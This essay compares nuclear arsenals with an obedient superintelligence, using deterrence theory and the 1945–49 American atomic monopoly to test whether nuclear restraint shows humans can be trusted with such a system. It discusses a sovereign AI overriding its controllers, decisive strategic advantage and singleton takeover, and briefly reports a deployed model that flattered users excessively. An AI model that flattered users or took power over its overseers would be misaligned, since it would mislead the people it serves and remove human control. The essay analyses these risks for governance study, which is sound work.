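# Nuclear arsenals and an obedient superintelligence compared as instruments of power

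## The argument from nuclear restraint and the two things it compares

Nuclear weapons have killed people in war only at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 1945. In the eight decades since, a few political leaders have been able to order further nuclear strikes, and none has done so. Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence find this record reassuring. They expect that AI may become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they want to know whether such a system should follow human orders or direct itself, guided by good values its makers have given it. The nuclear record seems to favour keeping humans in charge, since flawed humans have held a terrible power for decades without ending the world.

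Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. For most of the period since 1945, a few leaders have had the power to destroy civilisation, or a large part of it.
2. None of them has used that power.
3. Their restraint came from something that human beings or their institutions would bring to any great power (prudence, conscience, a sound chain of command), and did not depend on circumstances peculiar to nuclear weapons.
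4. An obedient superintelligence, one that does what its controllers intend, would be another power of the same general kind.
5. So it is reasonable to trust humans with an obedient superintelligence.
6. So there is less need for a sovereign superintelligence, one that acts on its own values and judgement and takes no orders.

A short version of the argument skips steps 3 and 4, although the argument depends almost entirely on them. A leader who holds fire for fear of retaliation shows prudence, which has some value, but that restraint doesn't show what the leader would do if nobody could retaliate.

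Steps 1 and 2 are better supported. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) describes how the US president alone decides whether to launch. An aide follows the president with the briefcase known as the football, the president holds a card that proves his or her identity, and millions of people could die on that one person's decision. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The record of restraint doesn't depend on every leader having been kind, since Stalin and Mao both commanded nuclear weapons and exploded none in war, though neither had an arsenal large enough to destroy civilisation. Step 2 holds only if "used" is read narrowly, because leaders have threatened nuclear attack many times, and a threat is also a way of using a weapon.

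Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a version of the argument in 2024 that places trust in institutions rather than individuals. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence, much as it did with the atomic bomb. He thinks private control would be worse, and compares a chief executive in command of a superintelligence to one in command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, laws, the constitution and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders have checked the American state's power for a very long time, including its power over nuclear weapons. The special governance structures of the AI labs, he adds, collapsed the first time they were tested.

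This claim is weaker than step 5 and probably easier to defend. Aschenbrenner is choosing between custodians, and allows that perhaps nobody is up to the task. A government could be the best available custodian and still be a bad one. His list of checks also includes people who can refuse orders. A general can refuse an illegal order, but an obedient superintelligence would, by definition, carry it out.

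*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report on how the United States might run a national programme, draws on the same precedent. It recommends mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no single person or group can wield the technology unchecked. The American chain of command is an odd model for this, because it is meant to stop anyone except the president from launching and does not require anyone else to approve the president's own decision. Members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit the president's authority to strike first, and Gibbons cites polling that found most Americans uncomfortable with the present policy.

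### Who gives the orders, and to what

Suppose a country has a border dispute with a neighbour, and its president tells a superintelligence to settle it in the country's favour.

An obedient superintelligence works out what the president means, including the parts left unsaid, and does it. If the president would be horrified to win by poisoning a neighbour's reservoirs, the system will find another way. Otherwise, its obedience gives the neighbour no protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system of roughly this type a genie. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of his book *Superintelligence*, describes a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, ideally following the intention behind the words.

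The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a fuller definition, with two conditions, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). First, the system does its best to follow the intent as well as the wording of the principles, regulations and instructions it receives, and has no other goal. Second, people can question or inspect it and get a faithful account of what it did, what it observed and why it made its choices. Barak says explicitly that such a system need not love humanity or be incapable of carrying out harmful instructions.

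A sovereign superintelligence would treat the president's wish as one consideration among others, or give it no weight. It might impose a border it judged fair to both countries, or decline to get involved. Bostrom uses "sovereign" for any AI that acts autonomously in pursuit of its objectives, which may be long-range, so an unsupervised AI doing an ordinary office job would qualify. Here the word refers only to superintelligent systems.

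The distinction between genies and sovereigns is a fine one. Both could ultimately accomplish the same things, but they differ in who has the final say. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thinks it is less obvious than it looks which is safer. A genie makes everything depend on the human who commands it, possibly a single person, while a sovereign is a strong agent whose goals may not match ours. The argument from nuclear restraint concerns only the worry about the human. If it succeeds, it weakens one of the main reasons for wanting a sovereign. Even if it fails, the case for a sovereign is still unproven, because the worry about its goals remains.

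The president in the example is a sole controller if no other government, company or group has a comparable system. A small group can be a sole controller too, such as the board of a company whose system is far ahead of everyone else's. If the neighbouring country has its own superintelligence, the president is not a sole controller, and the two countries' position is much more like the Cold War.

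A sole controller might also have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The president would have one if the superintelligence could disable every other state's missiles, submarines and air forces before any of them could respond. The advantage is relative to what everyone else has. A battalion with modern rifles, trucks and plenty of ammunition might have conquered much of the world in the year 1000, but would conquer very little of it today. *Decisive strategic advantage* also notes that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, since the dominant party perhaps has to be safe from every existing and future attack. This matters for step 4 because a leader whose arsenal can destroy an enemy country cannot use it to rule that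 country if the enemy can do the same in return.

If the president used such an advantage to take control of the world, the result would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is neutral, since it covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom does see a particular danger in a bad singleton. A badly run state today may lose out to its competitors, foreign powers may intervene, and some of its people may leave. A world government would face none of these checks, because there would be no independent states outside it.

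A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, and creating a singleton is one way to use it. The president could have the ability and leave the world as it was. This would count as restraint, which in this argument means not using a power one holds, whatever the reason.

### Taking obedience for granted

The argument assumes that someone will build a superintelligence that reliably obeys, though nobody yet knows how. Granting this assumption gives the nuclear comparison its best chance, because it sets aside a difference between the two technologies. According to a commentary from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, nuclear weapons have no equivalent of the alignment problem, which is the problem of keeping an AI system's aims and actions compatible with what its owners want. Keeping nuclear weapons secure means controlling people, through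 chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas advanced AI also requires controlling the system itself, which may outwit its makers. If nuclear restraint fails to show that humans can be trusted with even an obedient superintelligence, better alignment research will not change that.

In practice, obedience would be a matter of degree. Barak, who is optimistic, expects "increasingly better approximations" without guarantees, and offers cryptography as a parallel. Lengthening an encryption key shrinks an attacker's chance of success exponentially, so a little more effort adds a lot of security. It is unknown whether extra computing power would make obedience more reliable at anything like that rate. Barak worries more about partial success than total failure, because a system that seems obedient enough to deploy may have damaging exceptions that are discovered too late.

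Current models do not meet the assumption. Developers still find it very hard to train AI on tasks that are too difficult for humans to supervise, which Barak says include following instructions in complex settings. Testing before release also misses some failures. Barak gives the example of an OpenAI model that flattered people excessively, which became clear only once the public was using it.

### What people use the nuclear comparison for

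Gibbons notes that writers have compared AI to more than fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and judges that the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed. American officials use it when they want AI developed quickly. A congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following year. People who want to restrict AI use the comparison too. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) note that the UN secretary-general proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI equivalent of the American regulator of nuclear power plants.

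The most systematic account of the scholarly side is by Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw explicitly on nuclear history, institutions or strategy in order to recommend something about AI, and reviewed 43 of them. They fall into four problem areas:

- The early development and governance of a transformative technology. These works go back to the years after the discovery of fission in 1938, and to the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.
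- International security. Here researchers adapt ideas such as deterrence, for example by asking whether states could discourage one another from grabbing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the necessary infrastructure.
- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and also a frequent target of criticism.
- Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from the oversight of nuclear power and from the law on liability for nuclear accidents.

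Critics of the analogy usually reply that the two technologies are too different. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that improves many kinds of activity across an economy, as electricity does, while a nuclear weapon is a weapon. Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities, and their list of what is true only of AI includes that private firms lead its development and that its advantages do not plateau. (A country that can already destroy its enemy several times over gains little from another hundred warheads. It is hard to name the point at which a more capable AI would stop being useful.)

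Hatz answers that we can learn from the differences between the two technologies. Nuclear history provides concepts precise enough to describe how the strategic situation around AI differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. And it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously discussed equally radical ones. Copying a nuclear policy directly would require the two technologies to be closely alike, but these uses do not.

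The defence is a good one, but it doesn't cover the argument from nuclear restraint. That argument infers that leaders would hold back with a superintelligence because they held back with the bomb, which requires the two cases to be alike in whatever produced the restraint. Every difference that bears on those causes counts against the inference. The same differences are informative in the way Hatz describes, since they help show what the restraint depended on. Hatz also passes on two cautions from other scholars, that the nuclear age is a single case and that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Both are serious here because we would most like to know what the same leaders would have done without fear of retaliation, and for most of the period no such observation exists.

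Most of this literature is about treaties, arms races, inspections and regulators, and hardly any of it is about how people behave once they hold great power. Gibbons comes closest, comparing the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of the heads of AI companies, who could each eventually harm millions through their decisions. But Gibbons is concerned with the decision to release a model to the public, after which strangers may misuse it. A sole controller of a superintelligence might never release it, and the danger would come from the orders he or she gave it.

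Nuclear weapons and an obedient superintelligence differ in four ways that bear on whether leaders' restraint with one would carry over to the other. A nuclear weapon destroys things, while an obedient superintelligence could do almost anything its controller wanted. Building an arsenal takes a whole country's work and money, and a nuclear strike takes officers and crews who will carry out the order, but a superintelligence might need very few people's cooperation. Other governments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, but they may have no comparable way to notice what a superintelligence is doing or even that it exists. Leaders with nuclear weapons have mostly faced rivals who could hurt them badly in return, while the sole controller of a superintelligence would have no rival with a comparable system.

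## How mutual deterrence produces restraint and hides motives

Fear of retaliation can keep even a leader with no moral objection to nuclear weapons from using them. Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by threatening consequences, and it is mutual when each side refrains from attack because the other could still inflict unbearable damage in return. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, distinguishes deterrence from compellence, in which a government uses threats to make an opponent change course. A government practising deterrence only wants its opponent to leave things as they are. Deterrence is hard to study because an opponent that was deterred and one that never meant to attack both do nothing.

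### Why a nuclear power holds its fire

Strategists worked out the basic idea within a year of Hiroshima. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb's design, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. An attacker who did have reason to fear it would have to expect, even in victory, more destruction than any defeated country had ever suffered. Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack, because a leader has to decide whether to attack before finding out whether the other side will retaliate.

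The reasoning has four steps:

1. Each side has weapons that would survive a first attack. This gives it a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing the blow.
2. Each side thinks the other would probably use those weapons.
3. The damage would outweigh anything the attacker could gain.
4. So neither side attacks, whatever else it may want.

Owning nuclear weapons doesn't guarantee that any would survive an attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, criticised the common belief that two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. He estimated that if ten thousand missiles were used against a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving, even in a very strong shelter far from the others. He was replying to a journalist who had written that only an insane adventurer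 would launch such an attack. A retaliatory force has to do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A bomber with an 80% chance at each of the last five would complete its mission about a third of the time.

A nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Schelling (1980), in *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, a chapter of a book first published in 1960, explains this with two gunfighters. Either can kill the other, but the one who shoots first lives, so both are tempted to shoot early. If each were certain to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first.

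Schelling therefore concluded that missile submarines should reassure even the side they threaten, because a country whose submarines can't be found has no need to fire first. He also concluded that larger arsenals can be safer than small ones. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's missiles, and the defender needs 100 left over to retaliate adequately. If the defender starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200. If the defender starts with 400, the attacker must fire more than 800, and if the defender starts with 800, the attacker must fire more than 2,400.

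It is less obvious that the victim would retaliate, because destroying the enemy's cities would not bring back its own dead. Brodie wanted to prepare for retaliation by spreading the force assigned to it over remote sites, keeping that force out of relief work, and giving its commander enough authority to act if an attack had wiped out the government. An attacker also can't count on events staying under control. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, describes how President Kennedy worried more about human error than about the intentions of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy said, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word," when he heard that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union.

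Jervis thinks the important fact about large arsenals is "mutual kill" rather than overkill. Fighting Hitler made sense for Britain because, although it did not profit from the war, it was better off than if the Nazis had won. But an all-out nuclear war would leave both countries worse off than if they had made whatever concessions were needed to avoid it.

### The condition for a first strike

A little algebra shows how strong the restraint is. Give the status quo a value of zero, and let:

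- p be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, so that no retaliation follows
- W be the attacker's gain in that case
- D be the attacker's loss if retaliation does follow

The strike brings W with probability p and costs D with probability 1 − p. On average, it pays only if

pW > (1 − p)D

or, after rearranging, if p > D / (W + D).

Take W = 10 and D = 1,000 as an illustration. The chance of disarming the rival must then exceed 99%. A leader who is 95% sure of success should still hold back, because the average gain is 9.5 and the average loss is 50. The picture changes as retaliation becomes less painful:

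| Loss from retaliation (D), with W = 10 | Chance of success needed before a strike pays |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | just over 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | any chance at all |

The leader's character is the same in every row. Brodie made the same point when he warned that a bomb usable without fear of substantial retaliation "will clearly encourage aggression". He thought a secret monopoly of the bomb would be one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether advanced AI could create a similar situation by disabling a rival's arsenal, but are unsure.

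The condition leaves out leaders who find the status quo unbearable. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995) describes how President Anwar Sadat of Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 although he openly admitted that Egypt was weaker. Sadat was under intense pressure at home to regain the Sinai, had given up on diplomacy, and expected the military balance to get worse. If doing nothing is worth −50 to a leader in the example above, the chance of success the leader needs falls from 99% to about 94%.

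Waiting can also be dangerous because the rival might strike first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, included this risk in comparing a leader's two options, Strike and Wait. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack, and let L be the loss from taking the first blow. The average loss from waiting is then qL, and the leader prefers to wait only while this is less than the average loss from striking. Ellsberg called the value of q at which the two options are equally bad the "critical risk".

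Suppose L, like D, is 1,000. If a first strike has a 50% chance of disarming the rival, the critical risk is also about 50%. If the chance is 90%, the critical risk drops to about 9%, and a leader who would never attack for gain might attack because of an ambiguous radar signal. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether such fears could multiply between two rational players, with each fearing an attack prompted by the other's fear.

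Even a first strike would not prove that a leader was ruthless, because the leader might have acted only out of fear of being attacked first. The sole controller of an obedient superintelligence would have neither that fear nor the fear of retaliation that usually restrains nuclear leaders.

### What restraint reveals about character

Conscience can enter the condition as one more number. Let C be the private cost that a leader attaches to killing on such a scale. The leader now strikes only if

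pW − (1 − p)D > C

With W = 10, D = 1,000 and p at 99% or lower, the left side is negative. A leader with no conscience (C = 0) and a leader with C = 1,000,000 would therefore both refrain from striking, and an observer could not tell them apart. C affects the decision only when a strike would otherwise bring a net gain.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows roughly how little an observer learns from a leader's restraint. Suppose a leader is either scrupulous and never strikes, or calculating and strikes when it is advantageous, and the observer initially thinks these equally likely. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates about a real leader.

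Suppose that under deterrence a calculating leader refrains 98% of the time. The other 2% allows for the ways in which Ellsberg thought deterrence might fail even when striking looked like a bad choice, such as impulsive behaviour or subordinates acting without authority. After observing restraint, the probability that the leader is scrupulous is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 50.5%

Now suppose that striking would have paid, and that a calculating leader would have refrained only 30% of the time, perhaps from doubts about the size of the gain. The same observation gives

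0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 77%

When a leader shows restraint under deterrence, an observer becomes only half a percentage point more confident that the leader is not calculating. Restraint without deterrence raises that confidence by 27 points, to 77%. This still leaves almost one chance in four that the leader is calculating, which is uncomfortably high for someone who might soon command an obedient superintelligence.

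Scholars of international relations face the same difficulty when they ask how a state can prove that it means no harm. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal of good intentions is credible only if a state with bad intentions would be unlikely to send it. States with hostile aims often cooperate because others constrain them. If such a state is growing stronger, its good behaviour today may be a poor guide to what it will do once the constraints are gone, and it has strong reason to look friendly until then. The same is true of a government or company that expects to control a superintelligence in a few years.

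A state can learn more about a rival's motives by deliberately relaxing the constraints on it. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) formally models a declining power that withdraws from one region and watches what a rising power does there. The withdrawal tempts a hostile state to reveal itself, so continued cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. The test is most useful while the declining power is still strong enough to oppose a state that turns out to be hostile. Giving someone a decisive strategic advantage to see how they behave would be a much worse test, because nobody could respond if they behaved badly.

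### Archives, many leaders and lasting habits

Historians can look beyond behaviour for evidence of motives. Lebow and Stein used declassified documents and interviews with Soviet and American officials to reconstruct leaders' thinking in the crises of 1962 and 1973, and found a lot of fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev compromised over Cuba because both feared war. In 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, ruled out sending troops to help Egypt for the same reason.

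American leaders feared nuclear war even though they had far more weapons. In 1962 the United States had about 3,500 strategic nuclear weapons, and the CIA thought the Soviet Union could attack with 350 at most. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later recalled an estimate that perhaps thirty Soviet warheads would get through. He said that no president would accept this, and that the administration "felt deterred from using our nuclear superiority". So the archives do reveal motives, but the most prominent one in these crises is fear of war with a powerful rival, and the sole controller of a superintelligence would not have that fear.

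Lebow and Stein also found that neither superpower was ever dissatisfied enough with the status quo to be tempted into war. Jervis largely agrees, although he rejects the political scientist John Mueller's view that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace. In the terms used above, W was small. Being content is also different from having scruples, because a contented leader may become less restrained once he or she badly wants something.

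One of their claims does suggest a motive for restraint other than fear. They write that American leaders never considered a preventive war in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when a first strike might have destroyed the Soviet Union with relatively little damage to the United States. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, since McNamara's thirty warheads would have done terrible harm, and leaders content with the status quo had little reason to accept that harm.

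Memoirs and interviews are also imperfect evidence of leaders' motives. President Truman claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but researchers have found no record of a nuclear threat. Members of Kennedy's crisis committee disagree about whether he mainly feared a nuclear war or a conventional one. Even an honest diary from 1962 could record only what its author thought while Soviet missiles existed. It might contain clues about what he would have done without them, but he never had to make that decision.

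Many leaders in several countries have held back, and these small pieces of evidence for scruples do add up, but slowly. Even on the generous assumptions that all leaders are of the same type and that each case is independent, ten cases of restraint under deterrence would raise the probability of scruples in the calculation from 50% to only 55%. It would take about sixty such cases to equal the evidence from a single case in which a leader held back even though striking would have been to the leader's advantage.

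The real cases are far from independent, because successive leaders in Washington and Moscow faced much the same enemy arsenals. If fear of retaliation restrains a calculating leader every time, rather than 98% of the time, even a thousand cases would add no evidence about leaders' motives. Counting peaceful decades also introduces survivorship bias, because people can only do the counting in a world that survived.

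Leaders as different as Stalin and Kennedy all held back, so the cause was probably something other than character. It may have been their situation, or a shared norm such as the nuclear taboo, the idea that using nuclear weapons first is unthinkable. Few people would call Stalin scrupulous, yet he was cautious about war with the United States. A Soviet official told Lebow and Stein that Stalin feared even a few atomic bombs on Moscow would destroy the communist experiment.

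But deterrence may change the people who live under it. A leader who has seen how easily a crisis can get out of control might remain careful with great power of any kind, even after the danger has passed. The superpowers did seem to become more cautious. Jervis wrote in 1988 that they had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counts 1973. This is a reasonable hope, and the two-type calculation can't rule it out because it assumes that character is fixed.

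But the superpowers seem to have learned only to avoid a war that would destroy them, which is far from learning to leave weaker parties alone. According to Lebow and Stein, each superpower used nuclear deterrence in 1973 as an umbrella under which to seek or protect gains at the other's expense. Before the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev's confidence that even his small arsenal would deter Kennedy made him bold enough to send the missiles.

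A habit of caution would also have to outlast the fears that produced it. Cold War leaders feared escalation, accidents and enemy retaliation. Someone with an obedient superintelligence and no rival would have much less reason to fear any of these. That person might also be a company executive who had never been through a nuclear crisis. The best evidence on whether restraint lasts without fear comes from leaders who had nuclear weapons when their opponents had none.

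## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The nearest historical case of a sole controller is the United States between the summer of 1945 and 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. No other country had the weapon in those four years, so American leaders did not have to fear atomic retaliation. The comparison is imperfect because the controller was an elected government rather than one unconstrained person.

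The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan had no atomic bombs with which to retaliate. Historians still disagree about why President Harry Truman approved the attacks. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, thinks that Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender, and that the hope of a stronger bargaining position against Stalin reinforced a decision he would have made anyway.

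The day after Nagasaki, Truman told the military not to drop a third bomb without his express permission. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) traces today's system of presidential control to Truman's recognition of what the first two bombs had done. His order is some evidence of conscience, though it came after both bombings. Counts of the years of nuclear restraint usually start after Nagasaki, so they leave out the only time a leader with the bomb fought a total war against an enemy without it.

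### A small arsenal and large plans

The American stockpile was tiny for most of the monopoly. The official figures below come from a Department of Energy (1993) summary of declassified information. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group, gives higher estimates. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Bombs (official figure) | Total yield in megatons | Bombs (outside estimate) |
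|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Getting the bombs to their targets was an even bigger problem. According to the scholarly chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them between 1946 and mid-1948. A crew of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the crews together could prepare two a day, so assembling the fifty bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. The B-29 bomber couldn't reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so the air force needed bases abroad. Battle (2026), in the student essay *Atomic Cowboys*, adds that air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. The United States also had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and many of its target folders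 were out of date.

When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. Over 303 runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away. A bomb like the one used on Hiroshima would have done little damage to the target at that distance.

Hardly anyone knew how weak the force was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. Truman himself seems to have learned how weak the force was only in 1947. Someone present recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Military planners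 then thought defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs.

American war planners also had to guess how many bombs they would have. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes a 1946 plan that called for dropping 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities when only nine bombs existed. A 1947 plan, Broiler, allotted 34 bombs to 24 cities, including seven for Moscow, and its planners assumed that at least a hundred would be available. By early 1949 the current plan, Trojan, called for 133 bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. Trojan was designed as a response to Soviet aggression, with the first atomic strike on the ninth day of the war.

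### What the Harmon report expected

In October 1948 the secretary of defence asked what such an attack would achieve. A committee of six officers, two each from the air force, army and navy, answered in May 1949. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, studied Trojan's opening phase, in which bombers would attack 70 cities over about 30 days. (Burr gives the number of cities as 75, but the report has 70 throughout.) About 28 million people lived in those cities. The committee expected:

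- up to 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties
- a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviet Union could repair in time
- severe damage to about three quarters of oil refining, all production of high-octane aviation fuel, and nearly half of steelmaking
- almost no damage to the electricity supply

The committee concluded that the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" and that Soviet leaders would keep their hold over the population. Most Soviet citizens would resent the United States more and become more willing to fight, although a minority of uncertain size might hope for relief from oppression. The Red Army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would slow down only later, as fuel and equipment ran short. The committee also warned that atomic bombing would encourage every enemy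 to use whatever weapons of mass destruction it had, so the Soviet Union might retaliate even without atomic bombs.

The committee's damage estimate depended on favorable assumptions. The committee had instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target area, and it also assumed a circular error probable of 3,000 feet, meaning that half the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. LeMay's crews had just recorded 10,100 feet in an exercise. If bombing errors follow the usual bell-curve pattern, only about 6% of the bombs would have fallen within 3,000 feet at that accuracy. LeMay's force improved after the exercise, but the estimate still looks generous.

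The officers thought the bomb was the only means of doing serious damage quickly, called the advantages of early use "transcending", and wanted as many bombs as possible ready for delivery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted most of the findings but regarded those on Soviet morale as informed opinion. The officers were planning to use atomic weapons and had no interest in making them look weak, yet they did not expect the bombs alone to win.

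### Proposals to strike while the monopoly lasted

A country starts a preventive war because it expects a worse war later. Several senior Americans advocated one or came close to doing so. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who was willing to "knock hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs", and General Orvil Anderson, who argued that destroying an enemy's forces before it could use them was defence and not aggression. In 1947 an official board that had studied atomic tests in the Pacific concluded that only offensive measures would generally work as a defence, and that the United States must be ready to take them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman's attention, called the matter a political decision and did not object to the idea.

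Much of the boldest talk of preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. Anderson recommended such a war to an interviewer in 1950, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that August that he was willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Officials may have been more candid in private before then, but the prospect of Soviet bombs seems to have made them more eager to attack than they had been during the monopoly.

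Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as supporters of preventive nuclear war. In the late 1940s, though, Russell mostly argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, and he hoped that it would give way. This is compellence, although a government that makes such a threat has to be prepared for a refusal. Russell denied in the 1950s that he had supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had.

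*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, quotes von Neumann's well-known remark about bombing the Russians: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" Writers usually trace the remark to a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, which makes it someone else's recollection, and they tend to date it to 1950, after the monopoly had ended. It fits his known views, but it is weak evidence about the monopoly years.

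No president adopted any of these ideas. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against reading too much into this remark, because Truman was looking back from a time when deterrence had become the accepted doctrine. The plans of the 1940s were meant to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, and striking first suited that purpose. According to Gentile, the obstacles were doubt about what would justify an attack and a strong American belief that the country should not strike first.

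### The offer to give the monopoly up

The American government also considered handing its advantage to an international body. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan drafted by advisers who included Oppenheimer and were led by David Lilienthal. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run every plant capable of making bomb material, and leave harmless nuclear work to individual countries.

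The advisers thought inspection alone would fail, since inspectors would have to guess what each country meant to do with its dangerous plants. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, finding one run by a country would itself be a warning. A government might still seize a plant on its territory, but it would then need time to build weapons, which would give other governments time to respond.

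Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his negotiator, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the negotiations failed.

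Dialogue Review's explanation is that Stalin could see his side would be outvoted. That is probably right but incomplete, because the timetable was also hard for him to accept. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans temporarily kept their bombs and permanently kept their knowledge. Stalin had ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and there is little sign that he would have given it up in return for any promise. The CIA's 1950 *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* judged that Soviet concerns about security and sovereignty probably ruled out any agreement the West would accept.

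It is hard to say how generous the Baruch Plan was. A government that wanted domination would have had little reason to propose an authority that could punish the United States too. But the plan would also have stopped every rival from getting the bomb, under an organisation in which America's friends had most of the votes. Dialogue Review treats it as a benign attempt at the same goal as a first strike, a world in which nobody could challenge the dominant power. At most, the plan shows that the Americans were willing to give up their monopoly if they could be sure nobody else would get the bomb.

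### What the monopoly bought in diplomacy

The record of 1945 to 1949 suggests that the bomb did not give American diplomats control over events. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. In September 1945, at the first major meeting of foreign ministers after the war, the Americans hoped Stalin would be more willing to compromise, but he became more stubborn because he feared that any concession would invite more pressure.

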